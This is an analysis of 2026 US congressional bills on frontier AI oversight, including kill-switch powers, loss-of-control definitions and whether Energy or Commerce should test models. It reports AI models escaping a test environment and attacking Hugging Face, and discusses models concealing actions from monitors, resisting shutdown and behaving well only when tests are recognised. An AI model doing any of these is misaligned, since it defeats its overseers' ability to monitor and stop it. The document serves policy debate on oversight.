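Andrew Caprio, a legislative assistant to Maloy, told the newspaper that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had built its system from the answers of American models, so testing the largest developers would in effect test many smaller ones. His argument has some force for dangerous knowledge, because a copied model may inherit what testers found in the original, though developers can also add knowledge from other data. The argument is much weaker for safeguards and scheming, because the smaller company decides how to train its own model to refuse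 requests, and further training can change how the model behaves.

Covered companies would have to give the program secure access and technical information, according to *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, a report by the Utah radio station KDXU. The sponsors promise strong protection for trade secrets, on which the Risk Evaluation Act has no rules. Their press release mentions no fine for companies that refuse and no ban on releasing a system. Deseret News wrote that testing would come before public deployment, but accounts of the Risk Evaluation Act said similar things, even though that bill allows release before any test has finished.

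The two sponsors' offices described the bill differently. Jacobs called its provisions "common-sense guardrails", while Caprio said the research was "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Caprio's description fits the announced provisions better, because the program would develop containment protocols, mitigation strategies and technical standards but has no announced power to impose them.

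The ATOMIC Act keeps much of the Risk Evaluation Act. Energy would still run the program for seven years, use red teams, look for scheming and send Congress a first report within about a year, followed by annual updates. The reports would be more modest, however. The older bill would require the Secretary to propose a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. The ATOMIC Act's first report would describe trends, capabilities and risks and recommend whether Congress should pass more legislation. The sponsors' release does not mention superintelligence, nationalization or harm to labor markets, which the older bill covers.

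The choice of NNSA is also new, since the Risk Evaluation Act lets the Secretary decide where in Energy to place the program. The choice fits a limit that Congress had already put on NNSA's spending. *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, a U.S. Code provision, allows money for NNSA's AI research and development, including computing hardware, to support only its nuclear security missions from fiscal year 2026 onward. The provision comes from the defense authorization act for 2026, which the policy database AGORA lists under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*.

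A program that looks only for nuclear risks falls well within that limit. General testing for loss of control would be harder to justify there, though a lawyer could argue that evaluating a company's finished model is not research and development. Congress could also lift the limit in the law that creates the program. If it doesn't, the Secretary could put general testing in another part of the department, because the provision allows a lasting national-security AI research program outside NNSA. According to AGORA, NNSA may also support such research outside the Department of Energy if it recovers its full costs and its nuclear work does not suffer. CAISI could presumably buy help from a weapons laboratory this way.

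### What the kill switch bill would require

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) four days before Maloy and Jacobs introduced their bill. It would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security and have the Secretary act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at market prices for cloud computing. A company is a covered entity if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

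These numbers could change, because the Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Homeland Security could therefore widen or narrow the law's scope on its own, whereas under the Risk Evaluation Act a new threshold needs a vote of Congress. When updating the definitions, the department would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems and the need to cover work relevant to national security.

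Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

When it writes the rules, Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its work to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a step could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company that depends on a model might suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from the fault that prompted it.

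The bill would not require a company to show in advance that its switch can stop a model that resists. It would require an audit after the company confirms that it has carried out an order, and the department could investigate or demand documents before then. A shutdown at the company would also not reach copies of the model on other people's computers. Such copies may already exist by the time a system gains unauthorized access to its own weights, which the bill treats as a sign of lost control.

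Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article his office republished. This is true of a developer that only publishes the weights, since it does not offer a hosted service. But a company that earns $500 million from running an open-weight model for paying customers seems to fit the definition. Homeland Security could also change the coverage later, because how a developer releases its weights is one of the factors the department must consider.

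### What triggers a shutdown order

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident: sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down; concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage; and a "loss-of-control scenario".

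That term has a narrower meaning here than in the Risk Evaluation Act. It applies only when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context, altering safety restrictions without authorization, subverting monitoring or shutdown, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. A chatbot that answers in English instead of French would no longer count, because it has no unintended goal and the stakes are low.

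A minor incident, such as a coding agent editing a settings file to give itself access to another folder, might well still qualify, because altering restrictions counts even if it causes no harm. The Secretary's response would then have to be proportionate to the incident, which would rule out shutting down a whole model over access to one folder.

An incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming "or other structured testing". This exclusion is clearly meant to avoid discouraging tests, since testers deliberately put models in situations where they might misbehave, and companies would test less if every alarming result exposed them to a shutdown order. But it may also exclude the best-known recent case, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The bill came out days after the attack, which OpenAI said happened "during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies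 would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

It is debatable whether the bill would have covered the attack. Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs, so their later conduct arguably fell outside the exclusion. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. One of the models would probably have fallen outside the bill anyway because it was unreleased, and a company does not offer an unreleased model to others or earn $500 million from it. The bill's text is timestamped July 13, ten days before its introduction, and the drafters had probably settled the exclusion before the attack became public.

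The rival FRONTIER Act (U.S. Congress, 2026) also lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, but its exclusion for deception is narrower. It excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior", so if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of hacking skill, the deception could still count as an incident.

A company that receives an order must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users where it can and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is considered denied if the Secretary doesn't respond by then. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

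A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to keep a working shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. These are maximums, whereas the Risk Evaluation Act's $1 million is a minimum. For a large company, even $20 million a day could be cheaper than obeying. At OpenAI's average revenue in the third quarter of 2026, roughly $109 million a day, an order that stopped all its products for a week would cost about $760 million in sales, while defying the order for that week would cost at most $140 million in fines. A court order would therefore matter more than the fines. The Secretary could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance.

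### How a shutdown power differs from a testing duty

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary can act only after an incident, even if the system could cause a catastrophe. Incidents other than deaths or economic damage count even if they caused no harm.

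In the earlier example, the company could release its model even though government testers had caught it trying to switch off its monitoring. Homeland Security could not base an order on the testers' findings, because they come from structured testing. If the released model then switched off a customer's monitoring to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, the company would have 15 days from learning of the incident to report it, and the Secretary could order a restriction or a shutdown.

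Even if Congress passed both bills, Energy could not stop a model when it found a problem before release. Homeland Security could stop the model, but only after an incident, and it would depend heavily on the company to notice one. The Homeland Security bill treats concealment from monitoring as an incident, but companies are most likely to miss incidents when a system conceals its actions well. Energy's test results could show the company and Homeland Security what to watch for, but neither bill requires Energy to share its findings with Homeland Security.

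The kill switch bill fills a gap in the Risk Evaluation Act, which doesn't require reports of incidents after release. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that the leading companies can shut down their systems. A company can hardly respond to an incident without that ability, whichever agency does the testing.

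### The SAFE AI Act outline

On November 19, 2026, Maloy and Jacobs joined Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, in releasing an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They had not yet introduced a bill and were still seeking comments on its wording. The plan is much broader than the ATOMIC Act, which two of them had introduced less than four months earlier. It would require developers of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

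The announcement does not name an agency to run the system, so it does not show whether the sponsors still want Energy to do the testing. It also does not list what evaluators would look for. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work, which could mean government scientists or private auditors.

Jacobs gave the risk of losing control of AI as a reason for acting, although the announcement does not use the term "loss of control" either. She complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In July she had said her concern was a nuclear accident.

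Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government would have emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. As Jacobs describes this power, the government could use it before any harm occurs. If the eventual text matches that description, a sufficiently alarming test result might justify stopping a model. The kill switch bill does not allow the government to stop a model on that basis. States could adopt stronger rules.

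### The bills compared

| Bill | Agency | Who is covered | Is loss of control named? | Compulsory or voluntary | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, with a broad definition that mostly requires no harm | Compulsory; at least $1 million a day for violations | A report and recommendations; the company may still release the system |
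| Blackburn draft, Title VI | Energy | The same | Yes, with the same definition | Compulsory; the same fine | The same, but the report might help people who later sue the developer |
| ATOMIC Act | Energy, through NNSA | Developers that invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years; Deseret News adds very large users of computation | Only for nuclear weapons, material and facilities; scheming counts if it relates to them | Compulsory access; the sponsors' release mentions no fine | Mitigation strategies and reports to Congress; no announced power to block release |
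| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Yes, but only for unintended goals outside testing | Compulsory shutdown capability and incident reports; no testing duty | A test result cannot trigger an order; an incident in use can lead to restriction or shutdown |
| SAFE AI Act outline | None named in the announcement | Developers of frontier AI | Not by name in the announcement, though Jacobs cites models that escaped from tests | Compulsory, with civil penalties | Emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger |

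## The case for the Department of Energy

The argument for putting loss-of-control tests in the Department of Energy is that testing an advanced AI system takes people who can keep secrets, very large computers, and an agency that does not promote the AI industry. The department supposedly meets all three requirements. No sponsor of the current bills seems to have made the whole argument in public, so its parts come from older bills, a former deputy secretary of energy and outside commentators.

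### What the sponsors said

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal explained why they wanted federal testing, but apparently never why the Department of Energy should do it. In the September 2025 release from his office, Hawley said that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, and he wanted to ensure that "a federal entity is on the lookout", a description that would fit almost any agency. Axios quoted a memo about the bill that gave the purpose as collecting data on incidents such as "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". The bill's opening section calls for a "secure" testing program but doesn't explain the choice of department either.

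In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. That is a reason for the government to do the testing, but it applies equally to Commerce and the Department of Energy. Outside supporters also praised the bill for reasons other than its choice of department. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told FedScoop that it was a serious attempt at transparency and accountability, and MIRI valued it as a "proof-of-concept for mandatory evaluation".

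Maloy justified her ATOMIC Act by saying that the United States "already has the world's leading nuclear security experts in our National Laboratories," according to a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. She told Deseret News that people in different parts of the government already evaluate risks to classified nuclear information. Her bill would turn that work into a formal program. Jacobs said that nobody wanted "another Three-Mile Island", referring to the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania power reactor. The accident is a reason for caution, but hardly a reason to choose the Department of Energy, because a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, oversees civilian reactors.

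Maloy's reason is a good one for her own bill. Testers cannot tell whether a model has revealed secret information about weapons unless they already know it, and few people outside the Department of Energy's laboratories do. But a model can evade shutdown without revealing any nuclear secret, so giving the department general loss-of-control testing needs a different justification.

### The older argument for the laboratories

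The TEST AI Act of 2023, from Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, would have had NIST and the Department of Energy create testbeds for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions, including classified testbeds if necessary. His office's summary of the bill, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, described Energy as the only agency with enough computing power and data to build and test advanced AI.

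Despite that claim, the bill would have had NIST, not Energy, coordinate the work. NIST would also have contributed its experience in managing AI risks, while Energy supplied technical expertise and machines. The summary lists biased data, attacks on AI systems, misuse, and leaks of classified data as the dangers, but not loss of control.

Luján's cosponsors were Dick Durbin, John Thune, James Risch and Marsha Blackburn, who later copied the Risk Evaluation Act into her own package. Luján and three of his cosponsors represented states with a national laboratory: New Mexico, Illinois, Idaho and Tennessee. That gave them a local reason to favor their argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Local interest explains Hawley and Blumenthal's choice less well, since neither Missouri nor Connecticut has a national laboratory, although NNSA has a factory for weapons parts in Kansas City.

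The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* followed in July 2024. Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted to expand AI computing across the department's laboratories, which Manchin called "ready and able", according to Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024). The bill's findings support the case for the department by stating that the laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, that NNSA has both classified and unclassified computers for maintaining the nuclear stockpile, and that the department has led the world in supercomputing for decades.

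The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, at least eight AI research centers, and the hiring of 500 researchers. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists it as defunct.

Most of the bill was about building and using AI, but it also included a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The Department of Energy would have had to examine at least seven kinds of risk, two of which resemble scheming and loss of control. One was the ability of AI "to deceive a human operator or computer system", or otherwise act against an operator's goals. The other was its ability to act autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions". The remaining five concerned classified information, nuclear weapons, other physical threats, hacking and public trust.

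Energy was therefore a candidate for this kind of work more than a year before the Risk Evaluation Act. However, the 2024 list omitted resisting shutdown and self-copying, and because it referred only to "abilities", Energy could have complied by testing what systems can do without testing what they tend to do. The program also covered only risks relevant to the department's missions and put no duty on AI companies. Manchin and Murkowski later proposed a Senate amendment, also titled the *Department of Energy AI Act*, that kept both original items and added vulnerability to any "emerging or unforeseen risk" that the Secretary identified.

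In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed licensing the most advanced models, with safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Their framework, published by Senator Reed's office (2024), listed Energy as one of four possible overseers, citing its computing expertise, laboratories and experience with classified information. The other options were Commerce, a new agency and an interagency coordinating body. But when the four senators turned the framework into a bill with Maggie Hassan, they chose Commerce, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Hassan's office.

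### Secrets and clearances

Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, makes the fullest case for the department. He writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024) that the department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years, and that this habit is deeply ingrained among the contractors who operate the laboratories.

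Loss-of-control testing involves secrets even when it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Testers may hold a copy of a company's model weights, which a foreign government would like to steal. They also have to keep the tests secret, because a model trained on leaked tasks may learn to recognize them and behave well only during tests. And a detailed account of how one model switched off its monitoring could help someone else build a model that does the same.

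Companies would also worry about rivals learning their secrets. Poneman points to the Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing firms develop nuclear reactors under strict confidentiality agreements and separates the teams of scientists who work with different companies. The department could organize AI testing the same way, with one team for OpenAI's models and another for Google's. The comparison is limited, though, because the laboratory in Poneman's example helps reactor designs succeed, whereas AI testers would be looking for reasons to worry.

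Other agencies can keep secrets too, and CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. Many loss-of-control tests, such as checking whether an agent deletes a log or ignores an instruction to stop, need no classified information.

Classification also has a drawback, because outside scientists cannot check the work. This matters more in a young field, where testers might mistake a confident error for scheming. If Energy made that mistake in a classified report, the company might object, but independent researchers could not examine the transcripts to judge who was right. The Risk Evaluation Act would allow outside assessments where feasible, but those would be classified too.

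Hawley has reason to know the harm that secrecy at weapons sites can cause. His 2025 release includes a notice about his law to compensate Missourians under a federal program for people sickened by the nuclear weapons effort, including its radioactive waste.

### Large computers

Poneman also points to the supercomputers at Lawrence Livermore, Argonne and Oak Ridge, which he says are among the fastest in the world. The department would need machines of that size for testers to do more than question a model. For example, they might have to retrain a system to see how it behaves without its trained refusals.

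The model in the earlier worked example needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If a thorough examination used 1% as much computing, or 3 × 10^24 operations, a machine that performs 10^18 useful operations a second would need 3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 35 days. In the example, 45 days passed between Energy's request for the weights and the model's release, so the testers would just have time to finish. If five developers each submitted such a model, the same machine would need almost six months to examine them all. The company's own computers, 20 times as fast, could do each examination in less than two days.

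A large computer helps, but an agency may not need to own one. It could rent computing from a cloud provider or run many of its tests on the developer's machines, although the developer might then be able to watch the tests. The Department of Energy's supercomputers also have other users, including the weapons designers who need the classified machines.

The advantage may also be shrinking. Poneman notes that Energy has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD have announced new AI chips every year. A machine that opened as one of the world's fastest could be several chip generations behind by the time it was replaced. He concludes that the laboratories must adopt more private-sector technology, which would make them more dependent on the industry whose products they would test.

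### Independence from the AI industry

The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, and its secretary made CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, the industry's main point of contact in the government. An agency with that role may hesitate to publish a finding that hurts sales. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator outside the department.

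The Department of Energy has no general mission to help American companies sell software, but it does develop, use and promote AI. The 2024 bill would have had it create "best-in-class AI foundation models", meaning large general models that others can adapt. Bracken writes in *Nuclear weapons risk analysis, procurement and more* that the energy secretary has called AI the Manhattan Project of our time. The department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory signed an agreement with the AI company Atomic Canyon to speed up the licensing of nuclear power plants.

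Poneman wants the department to do even more of this. He expects it to advance AI, help keep it safe and supply the electricity that data centers need. An agency that pursues all these goals is not a neutral judge of AI, even if each goal may be worthwhile. If one of the department's laboratories trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, the department would be examining its own work, assuming the law applied to government systems.

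The premise is therefore wrong as stated, but a weaker version of it holds. The Department of Energy is interested in AI partly as a customer. A laboratory that uses a commercial model for weapons research has a strong reason to find out whether the model deceives its operators, more so than an agency that promotes trade. However, a laboratory that comes to rely on a supplier might test that supplier's models less strictly. Congress could reduce that risk by separating the testers from the staff who buy or build AI, but the Risk Evaluation Act does not require this.

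The bill would also have the Department of Energy design the tests, run them and recommend the permanent rules, roles that might be better separated. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a critique of a similar arrangement in Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA both sets the standards for designating the most advanced models and decides which models meet them. The critique is that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors.

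### The nuclear analogy

Much of the case for the Department of Energy rests on a comparison with nuclear technology. When the United States built the atomic bomb, it created laboratories where scientists could work on a dangerous technology in secret. Private companies did much of the work under federal supervision, and contractors still run the national laboratories this way. Poneman argues that these institutions suit a technology that companies develop but the government needs to understand.

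He also argues that Congress should set up oversight of AI before the industry settles into habits that are hard to change. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave nuclear power a comprehensive set of rules early on, while the internet developed without such a law, and adding security afterwards has been difficult and expensive.

Poneman himself says the comparison between AI and nuclear technology "breaks down rather quickly". The government controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies have most of the talent, money and intellectual property in AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch the few plants that enrich it, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes.

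Some of the history of nuclear regulation is less favorable to Energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, came to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power, and critics said it was too lenient with the industry. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research, promotion and the weapons laboratories to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Energy therefore descends from the part of the commission that Congress wanted to keep out of regulation.

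If Congress followed that model for AI, an independent commission would decide which systems companies could release, with technical help from Energy's laboratories. The Risk Evaluation Act does not violate this principle yet, because Energy could not refuse a release. The conflict would become serious if Congress later gave the program the licensing power that the bill tells the Secretary to study.

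### The senators' earlier plan for an independent body

Hawley and Blumenthal had once favored an independent regulator. In September 2023, when they led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, they released a framework that Blumenthal called the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. He hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. The idea of a new regulator had other supporters. In June 2023, the executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new organization to license AI software.

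The table compares the framework, as reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), with the senators' 2025 bill.

| | 2023 framework | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | An independent oversight body | The Department of Energy |
| Systems covered | Sophisticated general-purpose models, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations |
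| Main duty | A license, for which developers must run their own testing and risk programs | Taking part in the program and handing over materials on request |
| Who examines the systems | Developers test them; the oversight body may audit the companies | Energy tests them |
| Loss of control named? | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Required, with a public database | Not required |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for staff | Yes | No |
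| Right to sue over harm | Yes | No |

The framework was tougher on companies in most respects and would have made more information public. It also addressed the problem of regulators who hope to work in the industry. But it relied on developers to test their own systems, which the senators now reject as insufficient. The bill puts government scientists in charge of the tests and gives them access to the models' weights, so a department with its own laboratories is a more natural choice than it would have been in 2023.

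The framework dealt mainly with privacy, deepfakes, children and discrimination, and its national security section was about keeping technology from China and other adversaries. Two years later, the senators listed loss of control and weaponization first in their definition of an adverse incident.

The bill's sponsors may still want an independent body. The bill asks the Secretary of Energy whether permanent oversight needs "a new agency", so the Department of Energy might run the program only temporarily. After running it for a year, though, the department might be reluctant to recommend giving it up.

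### Why the senators may have chosen Energy

One explanation for choosing a security department is that Republicans might find it easier to support a program with classified tests and foreign adversaries in its mandate than another AI safety office. By 2025 the Trump administration had turned away from the language of AI safety, as FedScoop noted in its report on the bill.

The rest of the bill fits this explanation poorly. Its definition of an adverse incident also covers harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, and Energy would have to report to Congress on these subjects. Nuclear physicists have no special knowledge of them, and the departments of Labor and Justice would be more obvious choices. The senators stated these aims openly instead of presenting them as national security. Blumenthal's statement at the launch named threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil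 liberties, but not foreign enemies. Sponsors who mainly wanted cover would probably not have mentioned nationalization either.

The senators may instead have distrusted Commerce. The timing fits, since they introduced the bill less than four months after Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute and stressed voluntary agreements with industry. But the quoted statements contain no criticism of Commerce, and the energy and commerce secretaries answer to the same president. Other members of Congress evidently do not share that distrust, if it exists. The rival FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

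Speed is a better explanation for dropping the independent body. The bill gives Energy 90 days to start the program, and Congress could hardly expect a new agency to find offices, leaders and staff with security clearances in that time. The need for speed doesn't explain why the senators preferred Energy to Commerce, which was already testing models and could probably have started sooner.

The remaining argument for the department is its existing capacity. Biometric Update called the choice "pragmatic" because Energy already has supercomputers and experience in security research, and "provocative" because the senators could have proposed an independent commission. The bill provides no money, as Coyle pointed out, which makes more sense if the sponsors expected Energy to use people and machines it already had. Manchin and Murkowski, who wanted Energy to build new capacity, had asked for $2.4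 billion a year.

Capacity and speed probably best explain the choice of the Department of Energy. They account for the short deadline and the lack of funding, and they match the reasons other senators gave in 2023 and 2024. This is an inference. The bill does little to secure the department's advantage, because it never requires the Secretary to use the laboratories or their computers.

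## The case for a civilian agency

The argument for the Department of Commerce is that its testing center, CAISI, already tests the largest American developers' models under voluntary agreements. Congress could make that testing compulsory instead of creating a new program. Members of both parties have drafted detailed plans for oversight at Commerce. Under the House plans, however, private evaluators licensed by the department would carry out the compulsory examinations of AI companies.

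### What CAISI could offer

A team that tests one company's models in succession learns which safeguards the company can remove for a test and whether a new version behaves differently from the last. CAISI has this experience, while the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a program without it. But CAISI's access depends on each company's consent, and the company with the most worrying model has the most reason to withdraw. The center's experience is therefore a good argument for giving it legal powers rather than leaving it as it is.

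CAISI's place inside NIST also helps, because NIST routinely gets laboratories to agree on measurements. Nobody has settled how to measure scheming, so two teams could give the same model different tasks and report very different rates of deception.

The Future of AI Innovation Act would write part of this role into law. Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced it in the Senate in the current Congress. CAISI would develop guidance, standards and performance benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would run shared testbeds, using the national laboratories to evaluate what AI systems can and cannot do. Blackburn also copied the Energy Department's Evaluation Program into her own package, so she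 apparently considers the two approaches compatible.

A civilian agency can also publish more, so outside scientists could check its work, which they could not do with the Energy Department's classified reports. The Commerce Department would still have to keep some test tasks private, but it could publish its methods and results without revealing those tasks.

Commerce's remit could also cover every way a system might escape control, whereas Congress has limited NNSA's spending on AI research to nuclear security. But CAISI's 2025 mission statement leaves out loss of control, so a statute would have to add it.

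### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

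The draft would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the center would evaluate AI systems, write voluntary standards and receive $100 million a year for three years. The annual funding is slightly less than OpenAI's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Department of Energy would again have shared a testbed program with NIST and the National Science Foundation.

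Outside auditors would have done most of the compulsory oversight. Large developers would have had to hire one every six months to check whether they were following their published safety plans, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explained. CAISI's director would have licensed the auditors and received the developers' incident reports, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

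Opposition centered on preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO were among the groups that criticized this provision (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Ted Lieu and the other chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

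The sponsors then divided the package because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills containing most of its provisions cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for the most advanced systems became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
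|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money | $100 million a year for three years | Registration fees; the sponsors' summary mentions no other funding |
| Developers that must publish a safety plan | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
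| Outside review | An audit every six months | A yearly audit; for the very largest developers, also continuous assessment with reports at least every six months |
| Loss of control | Counts harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk | Names evading control as a catastrophic risk and loss of control as a reportable incident |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |

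The new bill moved authority away from CAISI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office assigns the rulemaking and licensing powers to the Under Secretary and does not mention the center. A critical post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. That criticism seems fair, since none of the nine sections in the summary sets up an office or staff, yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules.

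Another bill, H.R. 9363, might supply the staff. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have Commerce establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, a slightly different name from CAISI's, within 60 days of enactment. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without H.R. 9363, the Under Secretary could have wide legal powers but no guaranteed team of testers.

### How the FRONTIER Act treats loss of control

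The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses loss of control in two ways. A model that evades the control of its developer or user poses a "catastrophic risk" if it could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The bill also classes "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 72 hours even if it causes no harm, but it does not define the phrase.

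Without a definition of loss of control, companies and the Under Secretary could disagree about what to report. A company might argue that it still had control because it could switch the model off, while the Under Secretary might want a report whenever an agent ignored an instruction to stop. The Risk Evaluation Act has a long definition, but it is too broad and covers even a chatbot that answers in the wrong language.

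The reporting duty also applies to systems that a company uses only internally. Only the item on deception excludes behavior in certain tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face even though it began in an internal evaluation. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, responded to the attack by seeking new language in the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

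Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Under the bill, giving an outside expert access to a model mainly to evaluate it would not count as deploying it, a question the Risk Evaluation Act leaves open.

The bill places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The organization could see unredacted records and examine the developer's systems. The bill does not prescribe a particular test for scheming or escape, so each organization would propose its own methods when it applied for a license.

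Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard could be lenient. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and gives it a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. An evaluator would also struggle to estimate the chance that a model will escape, because there are few past cases.

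The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its development or internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

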